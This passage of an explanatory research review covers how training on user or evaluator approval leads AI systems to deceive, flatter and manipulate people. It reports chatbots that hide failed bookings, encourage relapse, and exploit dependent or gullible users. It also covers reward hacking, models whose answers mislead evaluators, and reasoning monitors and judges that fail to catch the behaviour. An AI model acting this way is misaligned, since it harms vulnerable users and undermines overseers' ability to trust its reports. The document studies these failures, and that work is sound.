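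A system could instead serve the wishes a user had at the start, but this can fail even when those wishes are sincere. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was unhappy.

A rule that uses only Bob's ratings can't tell whether an influence is welcome. If the conspiracy videos were exercise classes that Bob dreads at first and later loves, the ratings would still be −100 and +100, but many people would welcome the change. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers have to choose between systems that rarely do anything a user might object to and explicit judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. The 2022 penalty also depends on such a judgement, because someone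 has to choose the list of safe shifts.

### What field experiments show about real users

Only simulations have demonstrated the full mechanism, in which a recommender learns to change users' preferences because doing so increases its reward. Field experiments have tested parts of it, but some findings that seem to support it show only that feeds select engaging content. For example, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that posts in the algorithmic feed on X, formerly Twitter, had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. A recommender that matched users' existing tastes without changing them would produce the same pattern.

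The same study contains the best evidence that a deployed feed can change opinions. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of policy and news questions. For example, 25% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who didn't switch. They also followed more accounts of conservative activists. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other side did not change. One of the researchers, quoted in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026), called the effects small but noted that they took only seven weeks.

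The algorithm showed people more conservative posts, and some were persuaded. This is evidence of influence, but nothing in the study indicates that the algorithm promoted those posts because persuaded users would click more later.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on opinions. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people kept following the accounts the algorithm had led them to, although users who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ in ways the survey missed. This asymmetry affects how to interpret the largest experiment in this area, which only switched an algorithm off. For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with an Indian video platform to replace the personalised feeds of 2 million users with random posts, while 6 million others kept theirs. The replacement feed was similar to the random feed that the 2022 simulation used as its benchmark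 for natural change.

After a month, users with random feeds had seen 27% fewer posts that attacked minorities and had spent 35% less time on the platform. But when they did see such a post, they were 18% more likely to share it. Their political attitudes did not differ detectably from the other group's, in a survey precise enough to rule out a difference of 5 percentage points. Kalra concludes that people's tastes are largely fixed and that they seek out what the feed no longer supplies. This is good evidence that feeds don't change tastes from month to month, but years of personalised feeds may still have helped to form them.

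Another experiment offers evidence on whether polarising users increases engagement. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to reorder, replace or add posts for people on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months, with 9,386 participants including a control group. On average, their five alternative rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. An earlier experiment on X, which had 1,256 users according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, narrowed it by about 2 points in ten days. In the longer study, daily use fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit but rose by about 20 seconds on X. Less polarised users were therefore not consistently less engaged, contrary to the tampering simulation's assumption. However,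 the effects are tiny, and the new posts may have changed how long people stayed for reasons unrelated to polarisation.

Lasting changes in behaviour are also ambiguous, because they can come from changes in what the recommender shows as well as changes in what the user wants. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended, which the paper attributes partly to the algorithm having learned from people's behaviour during the campaign and adjusted their feeds. Someone who looked only at clicks might have concluded that the campaign had changed people's tastes.

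A direct test would randomly assign users to either a one-step recommender or one that plans ahead, then show both groups the same random feed and compare their choices. It would be strong evidence of the mechanism if the planner's users had become more predictable than the others, and if this effect grew with the planner's training horizon. Such a test needs a platform's cooperation, and companies rarely permit research that might damage their reputation, as Carroll and colleagues observed in their 2023 paper on manipulation.

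## Chatbots trained on users' approval

In the simulations of recommender systems, planning ahead raised the system's reward because the system could change what users wanted. A chatbot rewarded for thumbs-up ratings doesn't need to plan that far ahead, because it can raise its reward within a single reply by telling people what they want to hear or hiding what they would dislike. Williams and colleagues, whose booking chatbot lied about a failed reservation, call this feedback gaming. A user is gameable if a chatbot can get good feedback from them by harmful means.

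Companies still have good reasons to train on users' ratings. The ratings are free, while paid raters are expensive, and a chatbot that people enjoy brings in more business. But a chatbot may have a lot of information about a user, from earlier messages or from notes saved between conversations, so it could learn tricks that work on particular kinds of users. It usually has no information about the paid rater who will grade its answer, so from paid raters it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

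### How ratings became training data

The experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote about 128,000 different conversation openings. Other language models played the users. Training then ran in rounds:

1. The chatbot holds a batch of new conversations, 160 for each type of situation in most runs.
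2. A simulated user rates the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The simulator produces a probability for each possible rating, and the score is the average weighted by those probabilities.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Out of 160, that makes 10 of each.
4. The researchers adjust the chatbot using only these examples, and the next round begins with the adjusted version.

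The usual form of RLHF needs someone to compare two answers to the same prompt, but users normally see one answer and rate it or ignore it. Step 4 therefore uses Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and others designed for single ratings. Its name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose theory of how people weigh gains and losses inspired the formula. For a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ that got a thumbs-up, training tries to increase

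$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - z\right]\right)$$

The fraction compares the chatbot's current probability of giving this reply with that of a reference copy. The term $z$ measures how far the chatbot has drifted from the reference copy overall, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect. The function $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1, so training has less effect on a reply's probability once that probability has changed a lot. For a thumbs-down, the sign inside the brackets flips, and training makes the reply less likely.

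KTO can only reinforce replies that the chatbot produces, and a safety-trained model rarely produces harmful ones. Even so, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. A simpler method, which only imitates the best-rated conversations, produced similar behaviour, but more slowly and less reliably. The same behaviours emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, with 27 billion parameters.

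### What the chatbot learned in four settings

| Setting | Situation | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user feels drawn to something harmful, such as gambling or drugs | Discourages it | Encourages it and leaves out the dangers |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, which the user can't see | Admits the error | Claims success, talks the user out of booking, or carries on as if nothing had happened |
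| Advice on risky actions | A user is unsure whether to try something risky | Mostly sound advice, with some exceptions | Plays down the risks, so that many more users go ahead |
| Political questions | A user's question reveals their politics | Often agrees | Agrees strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was considering taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called this borrowing against her future winnings and advised her how to avoid detection. In a booking conversation, the tool's error message included an instruction not to give false information, but the chatbot still told the user that it had reserved a table.

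These behaviours influence people in different ways. The booking chatbot deceives people, while the advice chatbot manipulates them largely by leaving things out. The political chatbot is mainly sycophantic, meaning it flatters people or agrees with them even when that makes its answers less accurate.

The settings also differ in how much we can learn from them. In therapy talk, the researchers told the simulator what gameable users like, for example that the user wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. A chatbot that learned to do so had learned the behavior it was rewarded for, and the main surprise is how quickly this overrode its safety training.

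The booking assistance setting provides stronger evidence. Its simulated customers tended to give bad ratings when they heard about an error, and they couldn't see the error for themselves. Even sensible real customers are often in the same position. The advice setting is the least realistic, because every simulated user who took the risk had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly.

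### How the chatbot found the gameable users

At first, every simulated user was gameable. This was unrealistic for therapy conversations, since many people who seek help would rather hear a difficult truth, so the researchers split the users in that setting into two groups. Gameable users gave high ratings for validation, and the others gave them for sound advice. The chatbot saw notes about each user, including character traits. These notes suggested that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent.

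Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group almost as often as when gameable users were more common, according to Williams and colleagues' blog post about the study. It treated the other 98% about as well as it had before training.

One example involves two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who has shouted at his staff and wife and wants to stop. When the notes described him as receptive to feedback, the chatbot offered to explore the causes of his anger. When they described him as believing the chatbot's advice was infallible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

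To see why so few users can be enough, suppose gameable users rate validation 9 and sound advice 3, and everyone else gives the reverse ratings.

| What the chatbot does | Average rating if 2% of users are gameable |
|---|---|
| Validates everyone | 3.12 |
| Gives everyone sound advice | 8.88 |
| Validates only gameable users | 9.00 |

Targeting raises the average rating by 0.12 points, which a company watching only the average could easily overlook, but training is more sensitive to the difference. If the chatbot starts by giving everyone sound advice, only gameable users give low ratings. Their conversations fall in the lowest-rated sixteenth, and each round of training makes the chatbot less likely to give such users sound advice.

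Williams and colleagues suspect that the number of gameable examples matters more than their share of the training data. They compare this to how a language model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training data is about Paris.

The notes on character were a strong hint, so the researchers tried other cues, this time with half of the users gameable. In one test, the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target gameable users faster than it had with notes about gullibility, perhaps because a safety-trained model is more careful with users described as gullible. In another test, there were no notes and the opening messages differed only subtly. The chatbot had trouble telling the groups apart after one message but not after two. When the openings were identical, it could rely only on how the conversation developed,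 and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

These tests don't show that a chatbot could pick out a 2% minority from faint hints. With the ratings above, validation has a higher expected rating than sound advice only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. Suppose 75% of gameable users give a certain hint, and so do 20% of other users. If half of all users are gameable, the probability that someone who gives the hint is gameable is 79%. If only 2% are, it is about 7%, so sound advice has the higher expected rating. To target a small minority, the chatbot therefore needs a cue that is rare among other users, as explicit notes about gullibility were. Williams and colleagues likewise expect the chatbot's errors to depend on how common gameable users are.

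### Why the safeguards did so little

The researchers tried mixing standard safety data into every round of training. This data consists of pairs of answers with a judgement of which is better or safer. They used the preferred answers as good examples and the rejected ones as bad examples, hoping this would keep the chatbot from trying harmful replies. The safety data rarely helped much, even when it made up most of the training data.

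They also used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as a judge that could veto a conversation before the chatbot learned from it. In different versions, the judge followed a general instruction to look for harm, applied written principles, or scored harm from 1 to 5 and rejected anything above 2. In another version, they used rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Several versions reduced harmful behaviour, but none eliminated it, and no version was clearly the best.

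In therapy talk, the judge recognised most of the harmful replies, and by late in training it was rejecting nearly all the conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful. Williams and colleagues think the chatbot extrapolated from the mild examples that passed. If a slightly indulgent reply consistently gets a better rating than a slightly firmer one, training favours indulgence, and the chatbot can become much more indulgent than any example it was trained on. If so, removing every clearly harmful example from a set of ratings doesn't make the ratings safe to train on.

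In booking assistance, the judge overlooked the problem even though it could see the failed booking and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception. The chatbot stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it began to talk people out of booking. For instance, it told someone who wanted a film festival pass that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring. The customer might never suspect this advice, though they would eventually have discovered a false confirmation.

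In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll compared the problem to whack-a-mole. The reward for manipulation remains after each fix, so the behaviour can return in a form that the detector misses. However, the researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to measure how often the chatbot nudged people away from booking. This suggests that the model could detect the nudging when asked about it specifically, and that the difficulty is knowing what to ask.

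### What standard tests missed

A developer would normally test a chatbot for bad behaviour before releasing it. Williams and colleagues ran three public tests, on which higher scores are worse. One measures how much a chatbot's quiz answers shift when the user states an opinion. Another measures how much its comments on a poem, an argument or a maths solution depend on whether the user likes the work. The last measures how often the chatbot produces at least one toxic result in 25 attempts to complete a sentence.

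| Chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in comments | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Advice on risky actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original model. The one with added safety data scored clearly better than the original on all three tests, although it still encouraged harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. A developer who relied on these tests might conclude that the safety data had worked.

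This is partly because the test prompts contain no sign that a user is gameable. In the comments under the blog post, one of the researchers guessed that adding such signs would make the scores much worse. It would be fairly cheap for a company to repeat its tests with each user's stored notes, but the researcher doubted that this would catch everything.

The missing cues can't be the whole explanation, because scores rose only modestly even when all the therapy users were gameable. The harmful behaviour also carried over to new topics and sometimes to other settings. For example, a chatbot trained only to give advice on risky actions also lied about bookings. A better explanation is that the tests measure something else, since a quiz question gives a chatbot no opportunity to encourage a relapse or conceal a failed booking.

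### Reasoning that defends the trained behaviour

Williams and colleagues also asked trained chatbots to write out their reasoning in a hidden scratchpad before replying, which they had not done during training. The researchers wanted to know whether a chatbot that reasoned first would recognise that its advice was harmful.

In an extreme test, a man who had never taken methamphetamine asked the chatbot whether he should try it. According to notes given to the chatbot, he was dependent on it, and thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill him. The chatbot advised against taking the drug in only one of 20 attempts. In another attempt, it wrote in its reasoning that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". In a third, it misread the notes and concluded that he would die without the drug.

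Some of the reasoning openly mentioned exploiting a user's dependence. More often, it presented the harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, after people's habit of finding arguments for what they already want to do.

The researchers advise caution about treating these texts as evidence of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply. The instructions in this test were also unusual. They told the chatbot to keep asking why it had its goals until it reached "the root" of its motivation, which may have encouraged it to invent dramatic motives. The finding that reasoning rarely changed the advice is more solid than anything the reasoning appears to reveal about the chatbot's aims.

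*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) extended the result to reasoning models, which write out their thinking by default. The researchers trained the models towards goals that conflicted with later instructions. Motivated reasoning appeared in every setting, including some unrelated to safety. As training went on, programs that monitored the reasoning for bad behaviour became easier to fool. Large reasoning models recognised motivated reasoning about as well as people did, but companies often use smaller models as monitors because they are faster and cheaper.

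### Can simulated users stand in for real ones?

The main objection to the study is that no real people took part. A language model played the users, so the chatbot only had to learn what that model would approve of. The model's instructions specified what some of the users liked, the booking tool always failed, and risky actions always turned out well.

Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to measure how common it is. Their argument requires only a small minority of users whose approval can be gamed, and they give several reasons to expect one. Some people like validation, some rate a reply before its bad effects appear, and some may reward harmful answers on purpose. No user sees everything a chatbot does. They also cite a study in which training on the judgements of paid evaluators led a model to mislead real people. Repeating their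 experiment with real users would have been expensive, and perhaps unethical given what the chatbots said.

This reply adequately defends the claim they make, but it leaves open how often a real minority would be easy enough to identify and how strongly a company's other training would counteract the effect. In the experiment, user ratings were the only reward, whereas companies usually combine them with rewards for qualities such as accuracy and safety.

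The researchers also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This is weak evidence that such training was the cause, since companionship apps may attract more vulnerable people.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, a few months after the study appeared, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and the next day it started restoring the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

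OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In some cases, the model's memory of a user also made the sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that memory does so in general.

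OpenAI's checks failed much as the public tests in the experiment did. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations the company required before a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was "slightly" off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. Those results were very unlikely to expose the problem, because people's approval of individual replies had helped cause it.

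The Washington Post reported that the update had used versions of the methods that Williams and colleagues tested. That is accurate for the thumbs-up signal, and the episode shows that concerns about user feedback apply to a product with hundreds of millions of users. But it did not replicate the experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. OpenAI's account also does not mention the chatbot targeting particular users. The flattery was widespread enough that people noticed it within days, whereas a chatbot that misbehaved with only one user in fifty would be much harder to catch.

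In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people soon regret. But as the simulated recommenders showed, a system that optimises over a longer period can also gain by changing what people find satisfying.

### Training on hearts

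In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta report a controlled test of this kind of training on real users. They measured approval by the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from Meta's chatbot. They chose hearts over thumbs-up partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week.

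About one message in a thousand gets a heart. Han and colleagues collected a million examples, chosen so that a tenth had hearts, and trained a reward model to predict which replies would get one. They trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The weight on predicted hearts was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate one and 0.3 in the aggressive one.

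The researchers randomly assigned real users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The moderate version got 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and the aggressive one got 28% more. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. When training emphasized hearts too much, the model also learned to end its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because people often use a heart to close a pleasant conversation. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

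Both versions scored lower than the baseline on safety, and helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts increased. The paper's introduction gives a more favourable account, saying the 28% increase came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". The reward model also gave lower scores to some justified refusals, because users seldom send a heart after a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

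The study didn't examine whether the model treated vulnerable users differently, but at its scale, sparse feedback alone is unlikely to prevent such targeting. About 100,000 examples, a tenth of the million, had hearts. If 2% of those came from gameable users, the reward model would have about 2,000 examples of what these users like, with up to ten turns of each conversation to supply cues.

Users who set out to corrupt a model may need even less feedback to do it. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small number of malicious ratings from ordinary users can cause a model to spread false information to everyone else.

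### Do real users reward harmful replies?

The argument from simulation depends on some real people giving good ratings to replies that are bad for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, using software that let them study patterns without reading private messages. They searched for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their values. Claude confirmed some users' elaborate stories of persecution, and wrote complete romantic messages that others apparently sent word for word.

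Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Signs of severe vulnerability in the user appeared in about one in 300. That is well below the 2% of users who were gameable in the simulation, though Williams and colleagues saw little sign that targeting weakened as that share shrank.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average, for each of the three kinds of risk. Some people later regretted what they had done, including some who had sent messages Claude wrote and afterwards felt the words weren't their own. A thumbs-up given during the conversation can't reflect regret that comes later.

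Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic-style training might use, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes scored the riskier reply higher. This supports the claim that the incentive exists outside simulations, even when developers don't train directly on users' ratings.

The study doesn't show that training on ratings caused the risky conversations. These conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers don't know why. The mix of people who leave feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust the chatbot more and brought it more personal problems. People may also give high ratings to a chatbot that makes decisions for them because they want that, in which case the thumbs-up accurately reflects their preference, even though others think they shouldn't have it.

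## Whether human feedback teaches models to mislead their evaluators

Companies also train chatbots on the judgements of paid evaluators, whose job is to check answers. These evaluators have less reason than users to reward flattery, but they still make mistakes. Training that rewards their approval therefore also rewards whatever leads them to approve wrong answers.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case in which people trained a simulated robot to grasp an object by picking the better of two short video clips. The robot learned instead to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth.

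The robot could learn this position without any representation of the people watching. The position scored well because it fooled the evaluators, and training reinforced it. This counts as deception under definitions based only on effects, but probably not under the traditional definition, since nothing suggests that the robot intended to mislead anyone.

### When evaluators see only part of the work

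The people watching the robot were competent, but they had only one camera angle. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF does in such cases. They expect these cases to become common, because chatbots increasingly search the web and run software out of the user's sight. (The booking tool that failed without the customer knowing is another example.)

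In their model, the system produces a sequence of events $s$ with a true value $G(s)$. The evaluator sees only $O(s)$, such as a log, and considers what might have produced it. If $B(s' \mid O(s))$ is the probability that the evaluator gives to a sequence $s'$, the work appears to be worth

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s').$$

An evaluator comparing two logs usually prefers the one with the higher apparent value, and does so more reliably when the difference is larger. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything. Given enough comparisons, it therefore learns the apparent value, $G_{\text{obs}}$, instead of the actual value, $G$, and trains the system to do work that looks as good as possible.

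Let $J$ be the average true value of a policy's work and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average apparent value. The overestimation error $\bar E^+$ is how much the evaluator overrates the work on average, counting any work they underrate as zero. The underestimation error $\bar E^-$ is the reverse. It follows that

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar E^+ - \bar E^-.$$

Suppose training picks the policy that looks best, but a different policy is actually best. The chosen policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best one, so the left side of the equation is larger. The right side must then be larger too, which means that the overestimation error is larger, the underestimation error is smaller, or both.

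In the first outcome, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*, the system looks better than the best policy would, and the evaluator overrates it more. In the second, *overjustification*, the evaluator underrates the system less than the best policy, but the system's work is worse because it has given up something of value to make a good impression. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting detailing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

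### A worked example

In the paper's main example, an AI agent sets up software on a user's computer, and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent first installs a driver. It can then stop or try to install a second package, which may fail. If it tries, it can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log.

Stopping after installing the driver is worth 1 point, and installing both is worth 11. A failure that appears in the log brings the total to −4, and a hidden failure brings it to −5 because the user also dislikes the concealment.

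Suppose the installation works half the time. An evaluator who sees no message about the package thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is hiding a failure, and otherwise assumes that the agent stopped. The evaluator therefore values silence at ½ × (−5) + ½ × 1 = −2. Hiding a failure looks 2 points better than logging it honestly, but is really 1 point worse. The table shows the averages for this case and for one where the installation works only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure.

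| What the agent does after installing the driver | True value, 50% case | Apparent value, 50% case | True value, 10% case | Apparent value, 10% case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
| Tries to install the package and logs any error | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Tries to install the package and hides any error | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the 50% case, the best policy is to log errors, but training selects the policy that hides them, which is called deceptive inflation. Hiding errors looks better than logging them even to a suspicious evaluator, unless the evaluator is more than five sixths (about 83%) sure that silence means a hidden failure.

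In the 10% case, the agent should stop after installing the driver. But a suspicious evaluator would take the missing log output as a sign of a hidden failure, so training selects a policy of attempting the next installation with full logging, even though it will probably fail, to show that the agent is hiding nothing. This policy averages −2.5 points, compared with 1 for stopping. The problem is called overjustification, and telling evaluators to be more suspicious can cause it while fixing another problem. When Lang and colleagues trained a small reward model on a simulated evaluator's choices, the reward model led to the predicted policy in both cases.

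In this model, deceptive inflation differs from an equilibrium bluff in poker because it depends on the evaluator having wrong beliefs about the odds. If the evaluator knew the agent's policy and reasoned correctly about it, the apparent value would equal the true value on average. An evaluator who knew that this agent always hides failures would value a silent log at −5, so hiding would average 3 points, compared with 3.5 for honesty. Lang and colleagues consider such a well-informed evaluator unrealistic.

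The theorem applies to the policy that training would reach with unlimited comparisons, and doesn't quantify how much worse that policy would be. It also assumes that evaluators weigh every sequence of events that could have produced a log, which people can't do for anything complicated.

One possible remedy is to build into the training method what evaluators can see and what they tend to assume about the rest. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small tests in which standard RLHF had chosen a worse policy. The modified method found the best policy in three tests, but in the fourth the agent still hid errors. In that test, a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so the evaluator's choices couldn't reveal how good each behavior was, even to a method with an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs.

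### Testing the idea on people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the effect in real evaluators. They distinguish whether an answer is correct, whether people approve of it, and whether it earns a reward in training. Developers want correct answers, but these three can differ because the people who judge the answers have limited time, and the automatic reward used in training only approximates their judgments.

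A model that exploits a flaw in the automatic reward may produce text that anyone would reject. A more serious possibility is that people share the flaw, so the text that earns a high reward also misleads them. Wen and colleagues call this "U-Sophistry" (unintended sophistry) and tested whether it arises when nobody has prompted or trained a model to deceive.

The study used two tasks with checkable answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

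For the reading task, the researchers trained with two reward models: a task-specific one that learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments in an earlier study, and a general one that learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the replies of two chatbots. There was too little human data to train a reward model for programming. They had noticed that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This reward matched people's verdicts almost as well as those verdicts matched each other (a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63).

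People then judged the output of each model before and after training, on 250 questions per task. On the reading task, 35 evaluators hired online, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. On the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts. They didn't know which model had produced an answer, and nobody saw the same question twice.

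| | Rise in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three experiments, but correctness barely improved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators judged the trained model's answers less accurately than chance. Their accuracy was not much better than chance before the model's training either, which is unsurprising, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and few people could read one carefully in three minutes.

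Wen and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two reading experiments and for 90% in the programming experiment, so a few careless people can't explain the increase. Evaluators also worked just as hard on the trained models' answers, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When the researchers trained models on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

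### How wrong answers won approval

On the reading task, the untrained model's errors were often easy to spot because it invented irrelevant evidence, or argued for answer A and ended up defending answer B. The trained model argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason for agreeing.

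After training, the model's programs tended to pass evaluators' tests, even though the model had never seen those tests. The programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on testing. One program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. Before training, the model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its error was easy to find.

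Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. In earlier research, a similar probe had almost perfectly separated good from bad programs written by a model deliberately trained to produce flawed code on cue. Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model. One explanation is that this model, like the robot hand, had no internal signal of wrongdoing because it had only learned a style of programming that scored well. The experiment doesn't establish this, though, since a different probe might have succeeded.

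### Stories that the model could not read

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll planned to build on this work but found problems when they ran its code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), they argue that the reading experiments did not test ordinary RLHF, although the original paper claimed they did.

The first problem was that, in training, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the story the question was about. It could not check an answer, so it could only reward arguments for sounding right.

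The model in training couldn't see much of the story either. The code cut each story off after about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples lacked enough information to settle the question. A model in this position can only guess and then make the guess sound convincing. When the researchers repeated the original training, their models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

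Chandna and colleagues then fixed the set-up for the general reward model. They gave both the model and the reward model the full story. The original model, Llama 2, couldn't process texts that long, so they replaced it with the newer Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before it answered, and changed the reward model's instructions. They report that accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. The reward rose along with accuracy, so the reward hacking had disappeared.

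In their critique, Chandna and colleagues blame the reward hacking entirely on the missing text, but one of their own experiments suggests another cause. They kept the new model and the new instructions, but cut the stories short again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Either the newer model or the new instructions must have been enough to stop the fall. They didn't test which, and reply that the original result is fragile either way.

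This experiment is also less reassuring than it seems, because Chandna and colleagues count training as reward hacking only if the reward rises while accuracy falls. Wen and colleagues were worried about models that win more approval without becoming more accurate, and a model whose accuracy stays near chance while its reward rises may be doing that.

The re-examination left out a good deal, partly because each run needed eight expensive graphics processors for about three days. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators, rerun the programming experiment in full, or repair the experiment with the task-specific reward model, even though the stories were missing from that model's input too. They did find that the programming experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.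 But they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect on programming.

### The original researchers' reply

Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the critique that their models were "model organisms", systems built to exhibit a problem so that researchers can study it, and that flawed rewards were part of the design. They had not intended the models to deceive people, and they never prompted a model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception.

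They also defend the set-up as realistic. Common training software cuts off long texts, and companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories may have to accept this. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate evaluators who don't have time to check a long source.

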